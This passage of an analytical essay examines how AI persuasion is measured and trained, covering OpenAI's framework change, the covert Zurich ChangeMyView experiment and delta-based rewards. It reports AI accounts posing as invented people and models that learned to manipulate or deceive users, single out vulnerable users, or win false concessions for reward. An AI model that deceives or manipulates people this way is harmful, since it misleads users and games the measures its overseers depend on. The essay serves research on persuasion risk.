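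OpenAI then stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, the company's process for tracking dangerous capabilities. The original version covered persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, lists five criteria for tracking a capability: the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

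The announcement doesn't explain which of these criteria persuasion fails to meet. Influence through repeated exposure is not instantaneous, which may have been one reason, and OpenAI's difficulty in measuring it may have been another. The company said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

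Zvi Mowshowitz objected strongly in his blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thought tracking persuasion had been one of the best features of the original framework and that other laboratories should have copied it. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue or deal with it through its existing guidelines.

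In 2026, OpenAI still relies little on persuasion tests before release. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers the same three capabilities under the framework. OpenAI also simulates long conversations to test for emotional reliance, but it scores how many replies comply with its policies, not whether anyone's view changes.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements, includes harmful manipulation among its main risks. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other main risks, such as cyberattacks, but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

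Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework again in August, but the reason was a model's growing cyber capability. Some researchers outside OpenAI have begun to measure persuasion by whether people sign petitions or donate money.

### The Zurich field experiment

*Can AI Change Your View?* tested AI-written replies on the people whose views they addressed, which OpenAI's test could not do. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the Zurich team commented on 1,061 ChangeMyView posts from accounts that did not disclose their use of AI.

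The team first excluded posts that required knowledge of events after December 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply. For the generic replies, the models received only the post. For the personalised replies, another model inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model that the team had fine-tuned on comments that had received deltas.

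For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts. A language model compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner for harmful content. The system then posted it after a random delay, usually close to 15 minutes and never less than ten.

The team discarded posts that disappeared later, which left 478.

| Replies | Delta rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
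| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Fine-tuned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2–3% |

If the remaining posts were evenly divided, each kind of AI reply accounted for about 160 comments, and the generic and personalised replies earned fewer than 30 deltas each. Their intervals overlap almost completely, so the experiment provides no real evidence that personal information helped. The gap between either of them and the human comments is far too large to be due to chance.

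### The comparison with human commenters

Random assignment makes the three kinds of AI reply comparable with one another, but the team didn't randomly assign posts to human commenters, who choose which posts to answer, when to answer and how much effort to make. The human rate covers everyone who commented directly on a post, including people who wrote two careless sentences. The team counted a human comment as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion below it. This favored the humans, but probably not by enough to offset the careless comments.

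To address the problem, the team compared its results with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The personalised replies had a higher delta rate than 99% of these users, and than 98% of the "experts" among them, who had already earned at least 30 deltas. This result is more impressive because it leaves out casual commenters. But an expert's delta rate includes late replies and replies to posts about recent news, both of which the AI accounts avoided.

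Most of the AI replies would have appeared within the first half hour, which probably gave them much of the threefold advantage that Tan and colleagues found for early challengers. The Zurich team reports that its results held when it accounted for the time between a post and each comment, but gives no figures. Accounting for time also doesn't fully account for the order of comments, because a comment made after 15 minutes might be the first on a quiet post and the twentieth on a popular one.

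The missing posts are harder to assess because the team lost 55% of the posts it had commented on, and the remaining ones may have come from unusually receptive posters. For example, someone who starts a discussion and then loses interest might delete the post without awarding any deltas. In the worst case for the AI replies, none of the missing posts would have produced a delta. If the losses were spread evenly, the delta rate would then be 7.6% for the generic replies and 8.1% for the personalised ones, still about three times the human rate.

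So the missing posts probably can't explain the whole gap, and neither can a threefold advantage from replying early, but the two together could. Dividing 7.6% and 8.1% by three gives 2.5% and 2.7%, about the same as the human rate. It is unlikely that both extreme assumptions are true, especially since deletion presumably removed some unsuccessful human comments too. Still, the true advantage of the AI replies could be well below sixfold even if every delta was sincere.

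Because a tournament picked each reply from 16 drafts, the result applies to a system of several models and not to a typical reply from one of them. The comparison with people is still fair, since they also revise what they write. How much the tournament helped depends on how well a language model can recognise a reply that will win a delta, and more recent evidence suggests that it can do so only slightly better than chance.

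### Invented people and the ethics dispute

Most posters presumably believed that they were talking to a person, though some may have suspected otherwise without saying so. The team notes that nobody on the forum suggested that AI had written the comments, and takes this as a sign of how easily bots could blend in.

According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A poster could reasonably give weight to a survivor's experience and change their mind because of it, but they would have been persuaded by a lie. They might also award a delta without having changed their mind, because it felt unkind to tell a survivor so. In neither case would the delta show how the same argument would do if the poster knew its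 source.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers disclosed it afterwards. Ho (2025) reports that Reddit called it "improper and highly unethical", and 404 Media reports that the company was issuing formal legal demands. The University of Zurich's ethics committee had approved the study. A moderator told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025) that the accounts had broken Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation. The moderator contrasted the study with OpenAI's, which had used a downloaded copy of the forum's data and had not experimented on people without their consent.

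That contrast is fair, but OpenAI avoided the ethical problem by leaving out the people who wrote the posts, so its test has no reports of persuasion. Field experiments on the forum don't have to be secret from everyone. Manzoor and colleagues got the moderators' consent before hiding people's delta totals.

The Zurich figures come from an extended abstract that the team wrote while the experiment was still running. It leaves out details that would help readers judge the results, such as how many posts were lost for each kind of reply and the figures behind the timing check.

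### Could the posters have been readier to concede?

Even if the human and AI replies were otherwise comparable, posters might have awarded more deltas to the AI replies because they were easier to concede to, not because they changed more minds.

If nobody awards a delta without being persuaded, the delta rate is the persuasion rate multiplied by the admission rate, which is the share of persuaded posters who award a delta. If the AI and human replies were equally persuasive, persuaded posters must have awarded deltas to the AI accounts about six times as often (16.8 / 2.7 = 6.2). Since the admission rate for the AI replies can't exceed 100%, the rate for human replies would then be at most 16%.

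This is hard to believe. It would mean that at least five out of six posters who were persuaded by a human commenter didn't say so, even though the forum exists for that purpose. Human comments would also have to change the poster's view at least 17% of the time. An average post in the Tan archive attracts 24 people, so if each made one comment with that success rate, about four of them would persuade a typical poster. Differences in how often posters admit being persuaded could exaggerate the AI's advantage, but they probably couldn't account for all of it.

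False acknowledgements make the argument much weaker, because a reply can then earn a delta without persuading the person who awards it. The table shows four hypothetical scenarios that each reproduce the delta rates the Zurich team found for human and generic AI replies. All the other numbers are invented.

| Explanation | Persuasion rate (human / AI) | Admission rate (human / AI) | False acknowledgement rate (human / AI) |
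|---|---|---|---|
| Only persuasion differs | 5.4% / 33.6% | 50% / 50% | 0% / 0% |
| Only admission differs | 20% / 20% | 13.5% / 84% | 0% / 0% |
| Only false acknowledgement differs | 2% / 2% | 50% / 50% | 1.7% / 16.1% |
| All three differ | 4% / 12% | 50% / 75% | 0.7% / 8.9% |

If only false acknowledgement differs between human and AI replies, posters don't have to hide a change of mind more often from humans than from the AI accounts, but about one in six unpersuaded posters must award the AI reply a delta. That rate seems high if the argument had no effect on them at all, because posters have to explain how their view changed.

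Deltas seem less reliable as a sign of persuasion if persuasion means giving up the view in the post's title, because deltas awarded for smaller changes then count as false positives. Long, polite replies that raise several considerations might be especially likely to earn such deltas.

False acknowledgements can also favour the human replies, however. If 2% of unpersuaded posters and half of persuaded posters awarded a delta, whichever kind of reply they received, most deltas for human replies would be false. The true persuasion rates would be about 1.5% for humans and 31% for the AI, a twentyfold difference. A higher false acknowledgement rate for the AI replies would undermine the result, but the experiment didn't measure this rate for either group.

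The explanation is probably some mixture, as in the last row of the table, where the AI replies change three times as many minds. I would not put much weight on that exact factor. The experiment is good evidence that AI-written replies could earn many more deltas than ordinary comments, but weaker evidence that they changed many more minds.

### Language models as judges of persuasion

Asking real people whether an argument persuaded them is slow, and doing so secretly causes problems like those the Zurich team had. Asking a language model is easier. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, published in August 2026, tested how well eight models could identify which replies had won deltas.

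The researchers took 3,016 winning replies from the Tan archive and paired each with a randomly chosen losing reply to the same post. They used only direct replies to the post, and only deltas awarded without further discussion, so that each delta reflected a single argument. The models judged each reply separately. In the main test, they took the role of the original poster and decided whether the reply had changed the poster's view.

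Half the replies had won deltas, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The models were right between about 54% and 59% of the time, with GPT-5.5 the most accurate. The word-overlap model that Tan and colleagues built was right 65.1% of the time, but it had been trained on deltas and was tested on different pairs.

The researchers also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is zero for guessing and one for a perfect match. It ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because exactly half the replies were winners, kappa here equals the share of winning replies that a model accepted minus the share of losing replies it accepted. This difference is s − f for the judge, with deltas standing in for true persuasion. Even with GPT-5.5 as the judge, a real difference of 10 points between two persuaders' delta rates would shrink to less than 2. Correcting for this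 shrinkage would multiply any error in the measured rates by more than five.

Some of the models' apparent mistakes may reflect errors in the deltas, since a reply without a delta could have persuaded the poster, who didn't say so, or gone unread. Human outsiders might not do much better than the models, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI's evaluators were more reliable judges.

But some of the models' errors are systematic. Posters gave deltas more often to replies that introduced new words and ideas, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the wording of the post. Posters gave deltas to 42% of the replies that appealed only to emotion, while the models accepted 24% on average. Only about 1% of all replies were of this kind, so the exact gap is uncertain. The models accepted 49% of replies that combined emotion with personal experience, expertise or an appeal to authority,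 compared with 43% for posters.

A model judge would therefore rate some persuaders above others for reasons that don't matter to posters. Such a judge could be especially misleading in a system like the Zurich team's, where a model chose among drafts that could include an invented background for the speaker. If that model overrated claims of experience, it may have selected drafts that made them.

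Changing the prompt made an even larger difference. All eight models accepted fewer replies when the researchers asked them to predict, as outside observers, whether the poster had changed their mind. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of replies when it played the poster and about 20% of the same replies when it played the observer. A persuader's success rate on a benchmark that used this judge could therefore be high or low depending on how the prompt was worded. The researchers suggest that a model playing the poster faces the argument directly and tends to give in, as chatbots often do with their users.

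This resembles audience effects in people, who also answer differently depending on who is asking. A model, though, has no private opinion that a better question might uncover. A panel of different models would not solve the problem either, because the eight models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the posters.

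## Deltas as a training signal

The easiest way to train a model on deltas is to fine-tune it on comments that won them. The model learns to copy whatever those comments have in common, whether or not it helped them win. Because the training data includes no comments that failed, the model can't learn how the winning comments differ from them.

A reward model can learn that difference by training on winning and losing replies to the same posts to predict which will earn a delta. Developers can then use its predictions to choose the best of several drafts or to train the persuader. The persuader learns what distinguished winning replies from losing ones in the past, to the extent that the reward model captured it.

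Developers could also post the model's replies on the forum and use each new delta as a reward. The model would then learn whatever makes current posters award deltas, including tricks that no human commenter has tried.

Fine-tuning seems to be the only way of training on deltas that researchers have published. Those who trained models to persuade in 2025 and 2026 often took topics from ChangeMyView posts, but none appears to have used the deltas as a reward. We therefore have to infer the likely effects of such a reward from algebra and from models trained on similar signals.

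### What the delta rate pays for

Using deltas as the reward pushes a model to increase its delta rate, r = f + (s − f)p, where p is the true persuasion rate, s the admission rate and f the false acknowledgement rate. If all three change slightly, the delta rate changes by

dr = (s − f)·dp + p·ds + (1 − p)·df

Suppose a model persuades 10% of posters. If half of the persuaded posters and 2% of the others award a delta, the model's delta rate is 6.8%.

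| One extra percentage point of | Points added to the delta rate |
|---|---|
| True persuasion | 0.48 |
| Admission by persuaded posters | 0.10 |
| False acknowledgement by unpersuaded posters | 0.90 |
| Both admission and false acknowledgement | 1.00 |

Increasing the rate of false deltas raises the reward almost twice as much as an equal increase in the rate of persuasion, because 90% of posters remain unpersuaded and could award a false delta, while a newly persuaded poster awards a delta only half the time. Persuasion would raise the reward more only if the model already persuaded over 52% of posters. The reward rises most when the model makes all posters more willing to concede, whether or not its argument persuaded them.

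Training's effect on each rate also depends on how easily the model can change that rate. A better argument that persuades one more poster in a hundred still earns more than a warmer tone that adds 0.1 points of false acknowledgement. The forum's demand for an explanation probably makes false deltas hard to win. But a model can reuse a warm tone on every post, while each post needs a new argument. The incentive to persuade also weakens as false acknowledgements become more common. If they reached 20%, an extra point of persuasion would earn only 0.30.

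A reporting bias that is harmless in a ranking can become harmful in training. If persuaded posters are equally likely to award a delta to either of two commenters, the better persuader still ranks ahead. But training compares many replies from the same model and favours those that earn more deltas for any reason. If some replies make it easier to concede, the model will learn to write more like them, and the share of persuaded posters who award a delta will change.

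Suppose training raises the model's delta rate from 6.8% to 11.6%. The model may have doubled its persuasion rate to 20%, or it may persuade no more posters than before but now get false acknowledgements from 7.3% of the posters it didn't persuade. Correcting the new delta rate with the old values of s and f would give a persuasion rate of 20% in both cases. Developers would have to measure s and f again after training, and probably several times during it.

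Repeated fine-tuning on winning replies can have the same effect. A model might start with half its replies like those of the blunt persuader discussed earlier, who persuades 20% of posters and has a delta rate of 8.8%, and half like those of the courteous one, who persuades 15% and has a delta rate of 14.75%. About 63% of its winning replies would then be courteous. If each round of fine-tuning made the model reproduce the mix among its winning replies exactly, 93% of its replies would be courteous after five rounds. Its delta rate would have risen from 11.8% to 14.3%, while its persuasion rate would have fallen from 17.5% to 15.4%.

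### The fine-tuned model in the Zurich experiment

For *Can AI Change Your View?*, the Zurich team fine-tuned GPT-4o on comments that had won deltas before the experiment. They called this condition "Community Aligned" because they wanted the model to match the forum's writing style and unstated norms. Its replies had a delta rate of 9.0%, compared with 16.8% for generic replies from untuned models. The fine-tuned model's rate was still higher than that of 88% of regular commenters and 75% of those with many earlier deltas.

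If each condition had about 160 replies, the 7.8-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points. The fine-tuned replies probably earned fewer deltas, but the true difference could be small.

Fine-tuning may not have caused the whole gap. The fine-tuned replies all came from GPT-4o, but the untuned ones came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Claude wrote most of the drafts that won deltas, for example, the gap could partly reflect a difference between Claude and GPT-4o. The 16 drafts that the tournament chose among may also have been more varied when several models wrote them. A comparison with untuned GPT-4o alone would have shown the effect of fine-tuning more clearly.

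Winning human comments are also a modest standard for training, and imitating the average one could make a strong model write worse. Some of them won because they arrived early or because the poster was already close to conceding, and a model can't learn either advantage by copying the text.

*I understand your perspective* suggests that such a model might lose the habit of expressing trust in the poster. The paper compared winning human comments with replies from three untuned language models. Nearly all the model replies expressed trust, often with a phrase like the one in the title. Among the winning human comments, trust was the second rarest of the nine social signals studied. Yet crowdworkers who compared the two kinds of reply judged the model's more likely to change the poster's mind 83% of the time.

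Fine-tuning on winning human comments would presumably make these expressions of trust less common. If posters respond to them as the crowdworkers did, the delta rate would fall. This could happen because fewer posters changed their minds or because fewer felt like conceding, and the Zurich data can't show which. The experiment shows only that copying winning comments in this way did not improve on good untuned models. It doesn't show how a model would behave if deltas were its reward.

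### Learning from private ratings

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* also found little benefit from imitation when researchers selected successful conversations using private survey answers. Fine-tuning open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations raised the average shift in opinion by 0.26 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The weak result in Zurich may therefore have more to do with imitation than with deltas.

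The same researchers had more success with a reward model. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, at each turn, how much the participant's opinion would change. For each reply, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidates, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased persuasion by 2.32 points for the open models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from shifting opinions by about 6 points to shifting them by about 9, enough to match a much larger version of GPT-4o.

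Models that leading companies had already trained heavily gained only 0.63 points on average, and one of the two experiments showed no gain. The researchers suggest that these models' replies vary less, which gives the reward model less to choose from.

Here the reward model learned from answers that the chatbot couldn't see, so a polite concession during the conversation didn't count unless the participant repeated it to the researchers. Participants may still have tried to please the researchers, and a real change of opinion can come from bad information. Selecting replies with the reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points, while fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised it by 4.89. The false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive. But a reward for changing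 minds doesn't discourage false claims, even if it measures the change perfectly.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found almost the opposite pattern. They took a Llama model that they had trained on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing persuasive requests, and fine-tuned it on a collection of arguments. They then compared people's ratings before and after reading the model's output. The fine-tuning increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Training the model further to prefer arguments that had moved readers' ratings more added only 0.03, but each group had about 175 people, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

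The two results conflict less than they appear to. Dalmiere and colleagues fine-tuned on arguments without selecting the most successful ones, and compared the result with a model whose main ability was writing conspiracy articles. They used the ratings only in the later stage. Each preferred argument in that stage had presumably persuaded its reader more than the rejected argument had persuaded a different reader, so it may have been preferred only because its reader was easier to persuade. Pairs of replies from ChangeMyView don't have this problem, because the same poster could award a delta to either.

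Even so, a reward model for deltas might not be very accurate. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), four language models identified which of two messages had won a delta about 54% to 64% of the time, depending on the model and method. On the pairs that Tan and colleagues built, choosing the longer opening reply was right about 60% of the time. The tests used different methods, but they suggest that a persuader trained with such a reward model might mainly learn to write longer messages.

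### Training against simulated listeners

Researchers often avoid these problems by rewarding a model for changing the stated opinion of another language model. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) trained two small models to argue with Qwen2.5-7B. After each exchange, Qwen rated its agreement with a claim and with its opposite. *ToMAP* combined the two ratings into a score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning equal agreement with both.

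When the listener's score rose, the reward was the rise divided by the largest rise still possible. Moving the listener from 0.25 to 0.50 gave a reward of 0.33, while moving it from 0.75 to 1 gave a reward of 1. The full ToMAP method also gives the persuader a list of likely objections and predicts how strongly the listener agrees with each.

The table shows the average rise in agreement, in percentage points, with the listener from training and two others.

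| Persuader | Qwen2.5-7B (used in training) | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| With reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| With full ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| With reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| With full ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

Averaged over all three listeners, both ToMAP models raised agreement by more than GPT-4o's 12.5 points. But ordinary reinforcement learning made the Qwen persuader less persuasive to Phi-4, though more persuasive to the other two. The Qwen persuader also began to repeat itself late in training, despite a penalty for repetition. The Llama persuader improved with every listener, so training against one model doesn't always produce tricks that work only on that model.

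Han and colleagues also had people read 100 conversations and infer the listener's final attitude. These readers chose the same point on a five-point scale as the listener 78% of the time. This shows that the listener's ratings matched its behavior in the conversations, but not that the same arguments would have persuaded a person.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of listener. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, changing the listener made much more difference than training the persuader. The persuader, a small Llama model, trained against a larger one, and over three rounds its average effect on that listener rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points on a seven-point scale. Even before training, it moved a Mistral model by 1.34 points.

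A persuader can also learn one listener's weaknesses. In an experiment from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a model argued for an assigned answer without an opponent. Training raised its success rate at convincing the judge model from 36% to 52%, but it became more repetitive and adopted strategies that did not convince other models. Models trained by debating an opponent used more evidence instead.

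More varied or realistic simulated listeners might help. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that persuaders trained against a mixture of simulated listeners changed beliefs more on new cases than those trained only against listeners that weighed evidence by the rules of probability. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) scores simulated listeners on how closely their belief changes resemble people's. Ordinary prompted models scored 64, a listener with an explicit model of belief updating scored 81, and a human reference scored 80.

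Some gains do carry over to people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. In 56.2% of 925 comparisons, human participants said the trained model's product description would make them more likely to buy than the untrained model's. But the training often made models less honest. In the social media task, one model beat its untrained version in 57.5% of comparisons, while the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. That share fell for the other model, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

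### Rewarding the statement and the belief

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, separated what a simulated listener says from a measure of what it believes. After each visible reply, they copied the conversation and asked the listener three yes-or-no questions in the copy: whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether the listener felt more open to the proposal. They measured how much more probability the listener gave to "yes" than to "no", then deleted the copy so the persuader never saw the answers.

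The visible final decision resembles a delta, and the hidden answers resemble a confidential survey. When training rewarded only the decision and a judge's score for the persuader's strategy, listeners accepted 35.8% of proposals in full. Adding a moderate reward for changes in the hidden answers raised the share to 52.5%.

Doubling the weight on the hidden answers reduced full acceptance to 30.0%, although the listener's final answers were as favourable as before. When the researchers rewarded only the hidden answers, full acceptance fell to 19.2% and conditional acceptance became much more common. The persuader had learned to make the listener more receptive without getting it to accept fully.

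This is the reverse of a false acknowledgement, because the measured belief changed more than the public statement did. A persuader trained only on private ratings might similarly change listeners' minds while earning few deltas. But the hidden answers are also a kind of self-report, and "yes" always favours the persuader. One question asks how persuasive the persuader is, which a listener could answer favourably without changing its view. Liu and colleagues suggest also asking whether the listener feels pressured.

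Simulation also makes training much faster. Their best persuader needed 3,840 conversations, in 60 training steps of 64 each. The Zurich team took four months to comment on 1,061 posts, and at that pace, collecting 3,840 replies on the forum would take more than a year. Rare deltas would slow learning further. If a model with a delta rate of 6.8% wrote four replies to similar posts, all four would fail to earn a delta about 75% of the time. A training method that compares the replies with one another would then provide no signal.

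### When models learn to win approval

When a model's reward comes from users' reports, the model can learn to get the reward without helping them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes models trained by reinforcement learning on simulated user feedback, such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get positive feedback.

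*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar gap in a social chatbot with real users. A reward model scored version 12's replies higher in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But in a live test against the previous version, a measure of how deeply people engaged fell by 2.9%. The chatbot also used far more emoji. Its developers concluded they had trained it too hard on the reward model's predictions, and they now treat anything above 65% as a warning.

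A rising delta rate could hide a similar failure, especially if the model treated some posters differently from others. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, Williams and Carroll's models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) notes that this happens when users' traits are visible to the model. ChangeMyView posters have public histories, and the Zurich system inferred personal traits from them. If 2% of posters would award a delta under emotional pressure, a private survey of 500 posters would include only about ten of them.

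## Private and delayed self-reports

Most experiments on AI persuasion compare confidential ratings from before and after a conversation rather than counting public concessions. The researchers can see the final rating but the chatbot can't, and participants usually give it within minutes of the conversation ending.

### Before, after and a control group

In their 2024 study of conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 60% of participants to talk with a chatbot that argued against a theory they believed. The others talked to the same chatbot about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether they preferred dogs or cats. On the 0-to-100 scale, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second.

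The control group is there because ratings drift. In the first experiment, participants also rated 15 popular conspiracy theories. Among the theories they had originally rated above 50 and had not discussed, belief fell by 3.3 points in the control group, although nobody had argued against those theories. Some people give an unusually high rating the first time, more or less by chance, and a more typical one later. The persuaded group's ratings of such theories fell by 9.4 points, about 6 points more than the drift in the control group.

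A control group does not remove a demand effect that only the persuaded group feels. The table shows this with invented numbers.

| | Persuaded group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before | 70 | 70 |
| Drift | −2 | −2 |
| Real change of mind | −8 | 0 |
| Demand effect | −5 | 0 |
| Rating after | 55 | 68 |

The researchers see only the first and last rows. Ratings fell by 15 points in one group and 2 in the other, so they would report an effect of 13 points, although persuasion caused only 8. In general,

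estimated effect = persuasion + (demand effect in the persuaded group − demand effect in the control group)

Drift cancels out because both groups share it. Demand effects cancel out only if they are equally strong in both groups, and they probably aren't. Someone who has spent eight minutes reading arguments against their theory can easily guess that the researchers want a lower rating, while someone who has just been discussing cats has little reason to think so.

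Asking the same question twice might also reduce the measured effect, if people stick to their first answer to look consistent. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* discusses a 2021 paper by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, which found little sign of such distortions and recommended asking twice whenever possible. That advice is based on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey takers. Of the 198 works that had cited the 2021 paper by January 2025, 88 cited it only to justify asking twice.

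### The size of demand effects

One way to measure demand effects is to tell some participants what the researchers expect and see whether the results change. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) did this with five published designs and more than 12,000 participants. In one experiment, people chose between news stories from Fox News, MSNBC and USA Today. Some first read that the researchers expected them to prefer outlets friendly to their own party, and in another version some read the opposite prediction.

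Knowing the hypothesis did not make participants more likely to confirm it in any of the five designs, but offering them a 25-cent bonus for confirming it sometimes made them more likely to do so. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased one effect by 14 percentage points and another by about 5. It had no detectable effect on participants from a survey company, who seemed less attentive.

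Some people may guess the hypothesis without help. Participants who had correctly guessed the purpose of one experiment showed an effect 6 points larger in the next, though this could easily be chance. Assuming the difference was real, Mummolo and Peterson calculated that demand would inflate a typical effect by two or three points, from about 18 to 21. That inflation is far smaller than the 12 to 17 points in the conspiracy study.

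But it is easier to guess what the researchers want in a persuasion study. Mummolo and Peterson's participants saw one version of a text and had to work out what the other versions were like, whereas a participant arguing with a chatbot knows which position it is arguing for. Attention may matter too, because many of Mummolo and Peterson's participants read the hypothesis and still couldn't pick it from a list. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses the objection that demand effects seem so small only because participants are inattentive. People who write several messages about a theory they believe are probably paying more attention.

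Another method gives a range for the true effect. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, told some participants that the researchers expected them to give, work or invest more than normal, and told others that the researchers expected less. If these messages influence people at least as strongly as the hints already in the experiment, the average without any demand effect lies between the two groups' averages.

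In the invented example, suppose the request for higher ratings moves the persuaded group's average to 61 and the control group's to 69, and the request for lower ratings moves them to 54 and 66. The smallest effect consistent with these results is 66 − 61 = 5 points, and the largest is 69 − 54 = 15. This range includes the true effect of 8, but it is wide because the persuaded group responds so strongly to what the researchers want.

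De Quidt and colleagues used the method on 11 standard tasks from experimental economics, with about 19,000 participants. When the researchers only stated what they expected, the gap between the two groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations and never exceeded 0.29. When the researchers told participants "You will do us a favor" by doing more or less than normal, the average gap was 0.6 and the largest was 1.06. They think even the weaker message signals the researchers' expectations more clearly than a typical study does. A later review, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson's *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

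A persuasive chatbot makes the desired answer much clearer than most experiments do, but it doesn't ask for a favour, so it isn't obvious which message it resembles more. The two experiments in the 2024 conspiracy study had effects of 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations. A demand effect of 0.13 would make little difference to either, while one of 0.6 could explain more than half of either. People may also be less willing to misreport a belief they care about than to change how much they give away in an economic game, so neither estimate of the demand effect applies directly to chatbot persuasion.

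### Checks inside persuasion studies

Researchers can also check whether an effect differs among the people most likely to give flattering answers. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment during the 2024 US elections in which participants knew that the researchers were interested in social media creators. The researchers compared people's claims to have voted with official turnout records and found that 28% of participants had falsely claimed to have voted. The creators' effect on political positions was nearly identical for these participants and for those who reported their voting accurately. Turnout records reveal false claims without relying on participants' honesty, but someone might lie about voting to look like a good citizen without caring whether the experiment succeeds.

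Some AI studies indirectly test whether participants lower their belief ratings only to please the researchers. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, a report from the Anti-Defamation League, summarises later work on the conspiracy conversations. That work found that the chatbot persuades mainly through the facts it presents, and that it also persuades people who think they are talking to a human expert. If participants were only trying to please the researchers, the facts should matter less, because a chatbot that argues without facts makes the researchers' aim just as clear.

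Nautilus' *Conspiracy theorists can be deprogrammed* describes another follow-up, in which researchers told participants that the AI would try to talk them out of their theory and that they should try to convince it in return. The study tested whether the chatbot had succeeded because it seemed neutral, and the results did not support that idea. They are weaker evidence about demand effects, because announcing the aim could make some people more eager to comply and others more determined to resist.

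### Private belief and public posts

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75. Each participant talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it. The standard version promoted conspiracy theories just as readily, and raised belief by 11.9 points or lowered it by 12.9.

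These experiments had no control group, because earlier control groups had hardly changed their beliefs. Comparing the two directions still removes any drift that both groups share. It doesn't remove demand effects. Participants in each group might go along with the chatbot they talked to, which would exaggerate the change in both directions.

The third experiment happens to limit how much of the effect demand could explain. The researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, and its effect when promoting a theory fell to 4.6 points, partly because it failed to promote the theory in about 15% of those conversations and often argued against it instead. But even when it did promote the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard version's. Participants could presumably tell which side it was on in both versions. If the demand effect was equally strong in both, it can't explain more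 than 64% of the original effect. The limit is loose, and the comparison is between separately recruited samples, but it counts against the idea that participants simply reported whatever the chatbot argued for.

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 participants, added a measure of public expression. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote an imagined public post about their theory, as they naturally would, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to share it. Five language models judged whether each post supported or opposed the theory. The researchers counted participants as willing to promote the theory publicly if their post supported it and they rated their likelihood of sharing the post above 50.

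The table shows results for three of the four chatbots.

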